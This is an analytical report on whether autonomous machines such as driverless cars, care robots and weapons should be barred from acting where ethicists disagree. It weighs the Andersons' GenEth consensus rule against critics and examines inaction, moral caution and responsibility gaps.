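# Barring autonomous machines from acting under moral disagreement, and the moral weight of inaction

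## What is the dispute about?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave acceptably toward people when nobody is steering them. Most of the field's work goes into choosing a moral theory for a machine and turning it into software. But professional ethicists disagree about many choices, and some machine ethicists conclude that a machine should not act on its own where there is no consensus on which choice is ethically right. In this report, "the bar" means that rule. Its defenders claim that a machine has no authority to settle a moral question that competent people have left open, and that humans should keep the choice even if the machine then does less. Critics claim that holding back is also a moral choice and may harm someone. They add that keeping such machines out of use altogether loses the good the machines would have done.

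A driverless car comes round a bend at 50 kilometres an hour. Two people are standing in its lane, too close for it to stop in time, and the only free space is the pavement, where one person is waiting to cross. One ethicist would have the car swerve, because one death is better than two. Another would have it brake and stay in its lane, because the person on the pavement has no part in the danger and nobody may sacrifice her to rescue others. If neither can persuade the other, the bar forbids the car to act on its own, but it is hard to say what that would require. If the software brakes and does not steer, it follows the second ethicist's advice. If it shuts down altogether, the car hits the two people at a higher speed. It could sound an alarm and hand control to the passenger, who has been reading and has about a second to react. Or the bar may be addressed to people, and mean that they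 should not put a car on the road if it might face such a choice.

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or program that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to human control, so the line is not sharp. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, is not autonomous, because a person decides what to do with the estimate. The philosopher Fabio Fossa remarks that a fully automatic emergency service would be. His comment appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, a paper in which machine ethicists and commentators answer critics of their field in turn.

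Moral consensus is agreement about which of the available choices is right, even if people disagree about why. Consequentialism holds that an action is good if it maximises well-being, while deontology holds that an action is good if it accords with the moral rules or duties that apply. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two with a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing. The consequentialist approves because sparing him pain and humiliation outweighs the teenagers' amusement, and the deontologist approves because there is a duty to help people in distress. Since both reach the same verdict, the bar would not stop a machine from acting. At the bend, the ethicists also disagree about what to do. The one who counts deaths reasons roughly as a consequentialist, and the one who will not sacrifice a bystander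 reasons roughly as a deontologist.

### The exchange in the 2020 survey

In a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory in their programming, Tolmeijer and colleagues report that some authors think a machine "should not be allowed to act autonomously" when people have not agreed which action is the most ethical. They discuss this view in one paragraph, while explaining why the field matters. They attribute it to the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson's work on GenEth, a program that helps ethicists extract principles from particular cases, and to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 essay on killer robots.

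The second attribution, to Sparrow, is a loose fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates his essay with a "responsibility gap", the worry that when an autonomous weapon kills, neither a human nor the machine may be responsible for the death. That worry could remain even if everyone agreed about whom the weapon should have spared. Anderson and Anderson (2014) are a clearer case, because they say outright in *GenEth* that machines should not be making decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is correct.

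Tolmeijer and colleagues' first argument against the bar is that a machine does not escape the moral problem by not acting. They write that the decision not to act has its own moral dimension, and they point to the difference between active euthanasia, where a doctor kills the patient by lethal injection, for example, and passive euthanasia, where a doctor lets the patient die by withholding treatment. Ethicists have long debated whether letting die is less wrong than killing, but hardly anyone would say that a doctor who withholds treatment has made no moral decision.

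Their next complaint is about the good a machine would have done had people allowed it to act. Their example is the driverless car, which they say could prevent a large number of accidents if allowed on the road. Human driving kills approximately a million people a year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Andersons would accept the general point. In their share of the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected, they argue that it is ethically preferable to develop machines for work that too few humans are available to do, such as helping an old person who wants to go on living at home, provided the machines do it ethically. Both sides therefore accept that benefits are lost, but they disagree about what may justify the loss.

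Finally, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that forbidding certain machines would do nothing to stimulate discussion about how to resolve the disagreement, and that such discussion might yield more practical ethical insights. They offer no evidence for this, though one can see how building the car would help, since its builder has to write down some answer for the bend, which other people can then criticize. It is less clear that the cars have to be on the road for that. Anderson and Anderson designed GenEth partly to show where a disagreement lies. Two ethicists may see different morally relevant features in a case, judge the same feature to be present to different degrees, or give the features different weights, and the program can reveal these differences in a seminar room.

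### Two kinds of inaction

The survey's paragraph shifts halfway from a rule about what a car may do at a bend to a rule about whether there should be driverless cars. It begins with "cases with no consensus", meaning situations like the bend. The comparison with euthanasia stays at that level, with one agent and one patient at a particular moment. But the paragraph then describes the loss as "all the possible advantages of these machines", and its example is the accidents that people could avoid by letting driverless cars onto the road at all. By the last reply, the subject is "not allowing certain machines".

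These are different proposals. Run-time inaction means that a machine already in use holds back in a particular situation. Non-deployment means that people keep a machine out of use in a whole area of activity. The phrase "should not be allowed to act" covers both, which is presumably why the paragraph moves from one to the other without marking the change.

Fossa, in his part of the Poulsen and colleagues paper, distinguishes two approaches. A society can strictly forbid the delegation of morally loaded tasks to machines, though he thinks it naïve to expect purely moral considerations to decide the matter. Or programmers can make machines freeze when they meet a situation that calls for moral evaluation. For cars, he lists three options, which are forbidding the technology, building it with no moral sensitivity, and building it with some, and he prefers the last. He notes that a car with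 no moral sensitivity need not be unsafe, since moral constraints and safety constraints are different things. Such a car would still do something at the bend, but its makers would not have thought about it in moral terms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, ten of them in situations where ethicists disagree about what the car should do. Non-deployment would forgo the whole benefit. A rule that restricts the cars only in the contested situations would forgo at most the ten, unless holding back caused other crashes. The survey's point about accidents is therefore a serious objection to non-deployment but, on these numbers, a weak one to run-time inaction.

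How much a run-time rule reduces a car's usefulness depends on how often contested situations arise. The bend resembles the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is doubtful that any actual driver or driverless car will ever have to solve such a problem, because the puzzle allows only a few fixed options and supposes perfect knowledge of how each will turn out. If that is right, a run-time rule confined to such dilemmas would make almost no difference to the car's usefulness. But the moral questions of driving are mostly more ordinary, such as whether to speed, overtake riskily or drive too close to the car in front. The law settles the great majority of them, but leaves open some questions about when a driver may break the rules.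 If ethicists were split on many of those, a car barred from acting under moral disagreement would meet contested situations in everyday driving, and if it held back every time it would be of little use to anyone. Fossa likewise says that machines that freeze would not really function autonomously and would be less appealing. Run-time inaction would lose nearly as much as non-deployment only if there were a great deal of disagreement.

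By contrast, the reply that not acting is also a moral choice is strongest at run time, and the Andersons' own work helps to show why. Anderson and Anderson describe a car with a human driver and an automated control that can take over. The program compares two options, "take control" and "do not take control", and scores each on how far it satisfies or violates several duties. In one case the driver is speeding a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores plus one for keeping to the speed limit, and minus one both for respecting the driver's autonomy and for preventing imminent harm to a person. Leaving the driver alone gets the opposite scores, and the Andersons judge it the better option. In another case a person is in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out. Here, leaving the driver alone is the worse option. Two of the best-known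 defenders of the bar thus already evaluate inaction at run time, at least in cases where they expect ethicists to agree.

Deciding not to deploy a machine is also a moral choice, but different people make it, and they compare different things. A transport ministry deciding whether to license driverless cars has to compare years of human driving with years of driving by software. It can do this without deciding what a car should do at the bend. The comparison with euthanasia also does not fully apply to the ministry's choice. Somebody who thinks it worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one might excuse the car that stays in its lane, because it did not steer into a bystander. The same person might judge the ministry much more harshly for a ban, because a ban is a government action that stops people from using a machine that would have protected them.

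The objection that discussion would lose a stimulus applies to keeping machines out of use. It has little bearing on a machine that is in use and sometimes refrains from acting. A car that stops and records what it encountered and why it stopped would give ethicists more to argue about than a car that never left the laboratory.

The case for the bar has the same problem in reverse. Ethicists' disagreement about the bend is, at most, a reason not to let software decide what happens there. To conclude that driverless cars should be kept off the road, a defender must also argue that the car has no acceptable way of holding back in such a situation, and that the chance of meeting one outweighs whatever good the car does the rest of the time.

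Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) answered the two questions separately. The federal transport minister appointed its fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and an auxiliary bishop, and they agreed on twenty rules. Under these rules, automated driving can be licensed for the road only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. If it meets that condition, the risks that technology cannot remove do not count against introducing it, and introducing it may even be socially and ethically required.

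The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was far more guarded about what a car should do in a dilemma. It wrote that a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and that no one can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Its rules prohibit weighing victims by age, gender or constitution, or offsetting them against one another. The commission also held that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. These clauses favour different choices at the bend. The members evidently did not think this had to be resolved before the first licence was granted.

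The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did want the car to have a fallback action, which is what it does when it stops pursuing its task, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a human. Handing over will often be too slow, and the commission's rules call on manufacturers to make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary. Instead, in an emergency the vehicle must enter a "safe condition" without human help. The commission did not define that condition, saying only that a harmonised definition would be desirable. Stopping on the hard shoulder would presumably be enough for a car with a failing sensor on a motorway, but the car at the bend has no such place to go.

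## Why bar machines from acting where ethicists disagree?

The case for the bar grew out of a way of teaching ethics to a computer. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson collect cases of one kind in which ethicists agree about what to do, and a program searches for a principle that fits them all. They do this instead of picking a moral theory and programming it in. An early project concerned a health worker who must decide whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of the treatment she recommends or try again to change his mind. In *Towards Moral Machines*, a published conversation with two interviewers from the University of Athens, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report the principle the program found. The health worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and it involves either any violation of the duty not to harm him or a severe violation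 of the duty to do him good.

This method fails when ethicists disagree. Suppose one ethicist says that a patient's refusal should stand and another, given the same facts, says that it should not. No principle fits both verdicts. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists then have to find a morally relevant difference that would explain it. If they cannot find one, one of the verdicts has to be rejected, and the program cannot determine which.

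In 2014 the Andersons barred machines from making decisions where there is "genuine disagreement among ethicists". *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) barred them where there is "no consensus at present". The later wording covers more, since ethicists may lack a consensus on a question because few of them have considered it. The words "at present" also make the bar temporary. In both papers the Andersons expect the bar to exclude rather little. They think a consensus is likely to emerge in many of the areas where people will want such machines, including assisted driving and the care of the elderly. Their reason is that people will agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

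Susan Leigh Anderson gave a new reason for the rule in *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016), written for a general audience. She wrote that people should let machines function autonomously only in areas where ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour, or they risk a backlash against all autonomous machines. Earlier papers had applied the rule to decisions, but she applied it to areas of activity. The Andersons did the same in 2019, in their contribution to the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected. They would keep autonomous machines out of a domain if ethicists have no consensus about the situations a machine might face in it. Taken literally, this means a single contested situation would keep machines out of a whole domain, which makes the bar a rule against deployment. They also suggest the milder option of keeping a human in the loop where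 the ethics is not agreed.

The Andersons have not set the argument out step by step, but their papers suggest something like this:

1. An autonomous machine should act toward people only on a principle that its makers can justify.
2. Its makers can justify a principle only by pointing to cases in which ethicists agree on the right choice.
3. Where ethicists disagree about the right choice, there are no such cases.
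4. A machine that acted on its own there would therefore act on a principle that nobody could justify.
5. Humans can keep the decision, or do without the machine, and neither would be wrong.
6. So a machine should not act on its own where ethicists disagree.

One might object that people act without this kind of justification every day. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, a defence of machines that make moral judgements, point out that humans constantly face hard choices on which there is ethical disagreement and still make judgements. The Andersons have part of an answer to why a machine should be held to a higher standard. In their view, machines lack the qualities that allow us to hold a human morally responsible, so a machine cannot answer for a wrong guess as a person can.

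Scale also seems to me the best argument for the bar, though the Andersons do not press it. A driver who comes round the bend and swerves makes one choice in a panic, and the next driver may choose differently. When a manufacturer writes the choice into its software, every car it sells will make the same one until somebody changes the code. This turns a disputed moral opinion into a policy in which pedestrians had no say.

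Unlike the other arguments, the backlash argument applies even if the machine would do nothing wrong. Suppose care robots perform a hundred ordinary tasks well, and one robot, following a defensible but disputed rule, respects a patient's decision to stop eating and lets her die. If the public then turned against all care robots, it would lose their help with the ordinary tasks too. Someone who wants the benefits of machines therefore has a reason to keep them away from disputed cases, at least at first. Critics who complain of forgone benefits tend to overlook that Anderson shares their worry. In the same article, she even complains that designers have concentrated on making machines refrain from bad behaviour, often limiting what they can do and where as a result. But her prediction of a backlash is empirical, and she offers no evidence for it.

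Stanford CIS's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, an extract from a press article, reports that Anderson and the other professors the journalist interviewed agree that machines should stay out of areas of moral controversy.

### Moral caution

Premise 5 is that holding back would not be wrong, and the Andersons say less about it than about the others. If it is true, a defender could complete the argument with a more general principle, which Matheson (2021) calls the principle of moral caution in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*. It concerns a person who has thought about whether an act is a serious moral wrong, and who ought either to believe that it is or to suspend judgement. Under this principle, if she also knows that refraining is not wrong, she ought to refrain.

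His first illustration is a man named Vlad, who is crushing old cars at a junkyard for fun. As he loads the next one, his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into it. Another friend, Marco, has not seen the girl but is quite sure she isn't there. Vlad should suspend judgement about whether she is in the car, and he knows there is nothing wrong with leaving it uncrushed for the moment. So he would act wrongly if he crushed it, even if the car turned out to be empty, because of the risk he would be taking. A second man who knew the girl was elsewhere could crush the same car without fault.

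Matheson argues that moral disagreement can leave a person in much the same position as Vlad, who is missing a fact. His example is vegetarianism. Many informed, intelligent and open-minded ethicists believe that eating meat is seriously wrong, and many others equally well qualified do not. If the people best placed to settle the question have not done so, everyone who knows this should suspend judgement. Nearly everyone accepts that people may give up meat, and the debate is over whether they must. A diner therefore knows that she may order the lentils but does not know that she may order the beef. By the principle of moral caution, it is wrong for her to order the beef, even if eating meat is in fact permissible.

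Matheson accepts that the argument fails without agreement that eating lentils is permissible. He mentions a person who will die unless she eats meat, and terrorists who will blow up New York unless somebody eats a steak. In such cases nobody can claim to know that refraining is permissible, so the principle does not apply. He also cites a few authors who find vegetarianism itself morally problematic, one of whom argues that doing the least harm may require a diet that includes large herbivores. If ethicists came to divide over that view, the principle would not apply to ordinary choices about what to eat either.

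Matheson is writing about people, but his principle would also restrain some machines. Suppose a care robot looks after a woman with dementia who keeps asking when her husband will be home. He died years ago, but her children want the robot to say he is at work. Ethicists disagree about whether such comforting lies are acceptable, and some think they are seriously wrong. If a nurse is on the ward, the robot can say it will fetch her, and nobody would call that wrong. In this case premise 5 holds and the bar looks sensible.

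Moral caution cannot guide the car at the bend. Ethicists disagree about both steering onto the pavement and staying in the lane, so either may be a serious wrong, and neither is a morally safe option like eating lentils. A defender of the bar therefore cannot appeal to moral caution in this case.

The principle does not always favour doing less. Matheson applies it to charity, where ethicists disagree about whether it is a serious wrong not to give more. Almost nobody thinks that giving more is wrong, so the cautious course is to give more. By the same reasoning, caution would require people to introduce a life-saving machine if ethicists were divided over whether keeping it from the public was a serious wrong, but agreed that introducing it was permissible.

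Matheson considers an objection to the principle of moral caution. In a society whose best-placed experts were split over whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong, the principle would forbid such marriages, because remaining single is plainly permissible. One response is to accept this as an unhappy consequence of the society's bad moral thinking. The other is to weaken the principle so that it applies only if refraining involves no significant moral loss for the agent. A bar tied to what ethicists currently agree on faces the same objection. In that society, a hospital robot would have to wait for a human before treating a black patient's white wife as his next of kin.

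Matheson's weaker version would not help the robot unless it were amended, because it counts only losses to the agent, and it is the wife who loses by waiting. If a defender of the bar amends the clause to include losses to other people, the principle has to count the forgone benefits and so incorporates the critics' complaint.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Tolmeijer and colleagues also cite Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) in support of the bar. Sparrow imagines an airborne weapon, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has made no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have meant to frighten onlookers. Sparrow stipulates that none of its reasons justify the killing and that a human who did the same would be charged with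 war crimes. He then asks who should be charged when the machine did it.

His argument begins with the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. One reason is respect. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided on the killings and why. Another reason is practical, since war crimes trials would be impossible without defendants.

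Sparrow then considers who could meet the condition. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who sent it out took on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The armed forces would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. But a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argues that the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame an officer who did not control the choice.

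The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and on the accounts Sparrow finds most plausible, punishment requires that the offender suffer. That suffering would have to be able to move us to sympathy, and to remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare our own soldiers. Sparrow compares the weapons that armies are likely to get with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but do not understand enough to be responsible. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

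Ethicists all condemn the act in Sparrow's example. The difficulty is that nobody can be held responsible for it. He exempts the weapons in service when he wrote, which he thinks are comparable to other long-range weapons. He also accepts that having a human approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, though he expects the speed of combat to make this impractical. Even *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016), which rejects his argument, treats responsibility as central to it. His later objection in *Robots and respect* (2016), that such weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, is not about disagreement either.

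The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues the other side. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise his argument in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018): military robots could overcome human failings on the battlefield, because they would not rape or pillage and their makers would program them to follow the laws of war. Formosa and Ryan describe his design, in which one part of the software checks each action against the rules of war and another, the "Ethical Adaptor", can tighten those constraints based on the results of earlier actions. The rules of war require combatants to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets, so a weapon that followed them reliably might spare civilians whom angry or frightened soldiers would have killed.

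If Arkin is right about the engineering, this is a strong consideration, because more innocent people would die if such weapons were kept out of war. But it doesn't quite answer Sparrow's argument, because even if the weapons committed fewer war crimes than soldiers do, there would be nobody to try for the ones they did commit. The choice between the two views depends on whether one would accept more civilian deaths so that someone can be held responsible for each one. Sparrow thinks a war is unjust unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, but he defends this condition partly by its good consequences, and to that extent a reduction in atrocities would count against him.

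The bar and Sparrow's principle can also give opposite answers. Formosa and Ryan note a broad, though hardly universal, ethical consensus on the rules of war. If that consensus is enough, the bar would permit a weapon that kept strictly to those rules, but Sparrow would still object. If a driverless car's manufacturer has accepted full liability for what the car does at the bend, there is no longer an obvious gap in responsibility. The bar still forbids the car to choose, because ethicists disagree about the right choice.

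Formosa and Ryan think that such gaps are a practical problem which laws and conventions can fill. They mention a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance on the users of driverless cars, and they compare a machine's owner to a dog's owner, who is answerable for an animal he does not fully control. They concede that an insurance fund will not satisfy people who want a particular person punished. I think this would matter less after a road accident than after a massacre, so the comparison with dogs somewhat weakens Sparrow's argument when it is applied to cars but leaves it mostly intact for weapons.

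### Should machines make moral decisions at all?

The technology ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins want a moratorium on the sale of robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Unlike the Andersons, they make no exception for areas where ethicists agree. They go through the reasons machine ethicists give for building such robots and argue that none is good enough.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A heart monitor in intensive care is used where lives are at stake, but it doesn't need to make moral judgments. Similarly, a dog that visits a nursing home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to be moral. If this distinction is right, a society could bar machines from acting where ethicists disagree and still keep most of its machines, because they could do their work and leave the disputed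 decisions to people.

Ben Byford, a technologist who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, answers that software often has to act faster than people can think. He also cites research suggesting that the occupants of a driverless car are unlikely to stay alert, so it may be safer never to hand control to them. The division of labour that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend therefore works for some machines, such as the heart monitor, which can wait for a doctor, but not for others, such as a car that is about to hit someone and cannot wait for its passenger.

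They also hold that worries about harm are a reason to build safe machines, and that safety doesn't require morality, as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers show. Formosa and Ryan reply with cases in which safety is not enough. A robot built only to be safe won't rescue anyone from a river, even though it won't push anyone in. A robot that sorts emergency patients when medicine is short has to decide whose safety comes first. And a robot that makes a patient take her pills every time is safe in one sense but overrides her right to refuse them.

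I think one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples counts against them here. A couple have been drinking at home, a quarrel turns violent, and the woman runs to her car. Its breathalyser detects alcohol, so the car will not start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the story to show how hard it would be to program a device with the right ethics. But this breathalyser is a plain safety device of the kind they recommend, with no ethics programmed in, and it has trapped a woman with a violent man. In his reply, Adam Poulsen draws the opposite lesson. He would never give a breathalyser moral discretion, because its purpose is everybody's safety, but he would allow it in a powered wheelchair, where the user may steer for herself until she is about to hit something.

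Another example is an old man at home who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it unclear whether the robot should fetch it. The Andersons answer that two prima facie duties conflict here, respecting the man's autonomy and preventing harm. A prima facie duty always counts, but another duty can outweigh it. In their view, if the man's doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should call her and not pour the wine. The philosopher Erica Neely, another contributor, says it depends on what the robot is for. She thinks a care robot should probably refuse, unless the man is dying and the aim is to keep him comfortable, but a robot that merely fetches things should fetch the wine. These answers are more useful than a general verdict on moral machines, and some apparent disagreements would probably disappear once people specified the robot's job.

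Disagreement among ethicists plays a smaller part in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's critique than one might expect. They report the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's view that trying to program morality into machines is pointless because people will never agree on which theory to use. They raise disagreement themselves mainly to dispute the claim that machines would reason better than humans, since "better" implies a known standard. They say not everyone would approve of a car that drove off a cliff with its one passenger to save five people in another car.

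Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on plenty, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and that disagreement about the rest bears on how to build moral machines, not on whether to build them. This reply succeeds against Tonkens but is less effective against the Andersons, who already limit their machines to what ethicists agree on. Formosa and Ryan also say that a driverless car in an emergency has to choose regardless of any disagreement. That is true once the car is on the road, and they argue that it should be there because driverless cars would save lives. A defender of the bar could accept that a car on the road has to choose and still ask for evidence that driverless cars would save lives.

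Another worry is that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by Stanford CIS, compares this to wearing an exoskeleton for every movement and never using one's own muscles. Poulsen replies that Socrates had the same worry about writing and memory, and Formosa and Ryan think the danger arises only if such machines become widespread. If the worry is sound, it may favour barring machines only where ethicists disagree, rather than banning them completely. People exercise their moral judgement far more by arguing over a case that divides them than by deciding whether to push a child out of the path of a car.

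The roboticist Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable. In 2019 he thought it was too early for a moratorium on selling them, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. But he worried about hacking, because he and a colleague had turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than a line of its code. A hacker could do the same to a machine whose ethics every philosopher endorsed, so restricting machines to cases where ethicists agree would not protect against this.

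### Susan Anderson's change of mind

In the 2021 interview, Gounaris and Kosteletos asked whether ordinary citizens should have a say in the principles that machines follow. Susan Anderson replied that applied ethicists have expertise that others lack, but that conversations with Edmond Awad, who has studied public opinion on driverless-car dilemmas, had persuaded her that the public should have a say too. She said that until recently she and Michael Anderson had thought machines should not function autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, because such decisions are controversial, but that driverless cars now seemed to her a very different case.

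Her first reason is that everyone agrees that causing the least harm must be a central concern, and there would clearly be less harm on a road with only driverless cars than on one with only human drivers. The public is the obstacle, because a death in Arizona alarmed people and they know that the cars will sometimes kill. She therefore proposes to ask people what the cars should do when somebody may die, publish the results, and adopt the majority's view, probably society by society. That might be enough to get the public to accept the cars, and fewer people would then die overall.

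This is hard to square with what the Andersons had written before. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they barred machines from any domain that contained disputed situations. Now driving is allowed even though it contains them, because ethicists agree that fewer deaths are better. Ethicists agree about whether to have the cars, but they still disagree as much as before about the bend. I think the new position is better, since it no longer lets a rare dilemma decide whether a whole technology is used. But it also means that moral disagreement no longer rules out deploying a machine that does less harm than people. The same reasoning would apply to Arkin's robots if they did less harm than soldiers, though she does not discuss that case.

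In the Andersons' theory, the duty to prevent harm is prima facie, meaning that other duties can outweigh it. They reject theories with a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, because those theories have exceptions. Everyone therefore agrees that harm matters, but the two ethicists at the bend disagree about whether it matters enough to outweigh every other consideration. Her reason supports the decision to allow the cars, if no comparably weighty reason counts against them. It doesn't settle where the car should steer, so she relies on the majority for that.

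A majority of laypeople is not a consensus of ethicists, and Anderson had told AI researchers in her 2016 article that ethics goes far beyond laypeople's intuitions. But she was concerned about public opinion in both 2016 and 2021. In 2016 she feared that people would turn against all autonomous machines if some of them acted on disputed questions, so she wanted to bar machines from acting on them. By 2021 people were already resisting the cars, and she hoped to win people over by letting the public answer the disputed questions.

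Her second reason is that nothing has really changed. She still believes that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, and she says that humans do make them here, because they gave the cars their rules and will be accountable if somebody questions the results. As it stands, this reason would apply to every programmed machine. Humans give each one its rules, or at least the procedure by which it learns them, so no machine would ever decide anything and the bar would never apply. If this reason had been available in 2014, there would have been no need to keep machines away from disputed cases.

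A narrower reading of the bar is more plausible. It forbids a machine to settle an open moral question that no human has settled for it, but permits the machine to carry out an answer for which people have taken responsibility. Someone who has considered the bend in advance, chosen a rule for it and put their name to the choice has made the decision in a way that a programmer who never thought about it has not. This reading would also partly answer Sparrow's concern, as long as the car does not learn to depart from the rule.

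It does not resolve the worry about scale, since every car would still follow the same disputed answer. The people on the pavement would now have had a vote, but they might have been outvoted. For example, a majority could want cars to spare the young before the old, which the German ethics commission's rules prohibit. Anderson and colleagues include her answer to this sort of problem. She expects people to challenge the majority's policies over time and replace them, as they do with laws, and hopes that ethicists will help to improve them.

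## How much disagreement would trigger the bar?

Applying the consensus rule that Susan and Michael Anderson wrote in 2014 requires deciding who has to agree, how many of them, and about what. It is therefore hard to say what would count as a consensus under the rule, though the majority vote that Susan Anderson proposed in 2021 would not.

GenEth's scores let us ask fairly precisely what people must agree about. The program can reveal disagreements over features, their degree or their weight, and these are easiest to see in the driving cases that Anderson and Anderson use. In one, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and -1 for respecting his autonomy, and leaving him alone gets the opposite scores. The Andersons judge that the car should take over. An ethicist who accepted every score but gave autonomy more weight would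 have the car leave him alone.

In another case, a driver starts to brake for a bale of hay in his lane, but a vehicle close behind will run into him if he brakes suddenly. The Andersons score leaving him alone at minus two for preventing imminent harm. Somebody who expected only a bump might score it at minus one, which is a disagreement about degree. When the driver is speeding to a hospital, the score for preventing harm favours letting him speed, presumably because of the sick passenger. An ethicist who also wanted to score the danger to people crossing the road would be adding a feature.

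It matters which of these disagreements triggers the bar. Ethicists who disagree about degree may only lack data, since crash tests could show how hard the vehicle behind would hit, but no test will show how much autonomy weighs against staying in lane.

A machine needs a principle that covers new cases, so requiring agreement only on the verdict may not be enough. People can agree on every case they have discussed while holding different principles. Suppose two ethicists both want the car to take over from the drifting driver, one because drivers should keep to their lanes and the other because drifting drivers hit people. They would disagree about whether it should take over on an empty desert road, and they might not discover this until the car was in that situation.

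### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons have tried to measure agreement with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its conversation with a person's. In the Andersons' test, ethicists answer the same moral questions as the program, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take their medication, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's.

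The Andersons had trained GenEth on the cases in about 60 per cent of the questions, and it was bound to return the verdicts it had learned for them. Most of the test therefore compared the outside ethicists with the project's own judgment. The project's ethicist agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent.

That is still high, and it is some evidence that ethicists agree on more than their reputation suggests. But four outsiders are a small sample, and the Andersons picked the cases themselves rather than drawing them from situations a machine would routinely face. The test therefore cannot show how often a working machine would face a choice that divides ethicists.

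The Andersons' interpretation of the result is more useful here than the score, because it shows how much disagreement they accept in a consensus. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 dilemmas. One or two dissented on each of the other 11, and the Andersons conclude that there was a consensus on all 28. Their totals give 17 dissenting answers, so six dilemmas must have split three to two and five must have split four to one. Since the project's ethicist always sided with the program, the four outside ethicists were evenly divided on the six closest dilemmas.

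Most people would call three against two a disagreement. The Andersons think clearer wording would have increased agreement, and they may be right about some of the splits. They point out that the most contested area was refusal of treatment, where they think a machine is less likely to be working. They also suggest that a principle might carry a degree of certainty based on the size of the majority behind it. This is sensible, but it makes consensus a matter of degree, and a rule that forbids machines to act needs a cut-off.

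### Counting philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a much larger count for the trolley problem from the latest PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed in late 2020. Of those who answered, 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley to save the five, 13 per cent were against, and 23 per cent gave another answer. In the footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge, 22 per cent would push him, 56 per cent would not, and 22 per cent gave another answer. The respondents agreed less about theory. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was the most popular view with 37 per cent, followed by deontology with 32 and consequentialism with 31, and some people chose more than one.

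Whether there is a consensus on these cases depends on the threshold:

| What counts as a consensus | GenEth's 28 dilemmas | Divert the trolley | Do not push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody agrees | 17 pass | No | No |
| 80% of everyone asked | 22 pass | No (63%) | No (56%) |
| 80% of those who take a side | 22 pass | Yes (83%) | No (72%) |
| A majority of everyone asked | 28 pass | Yes | Yes |

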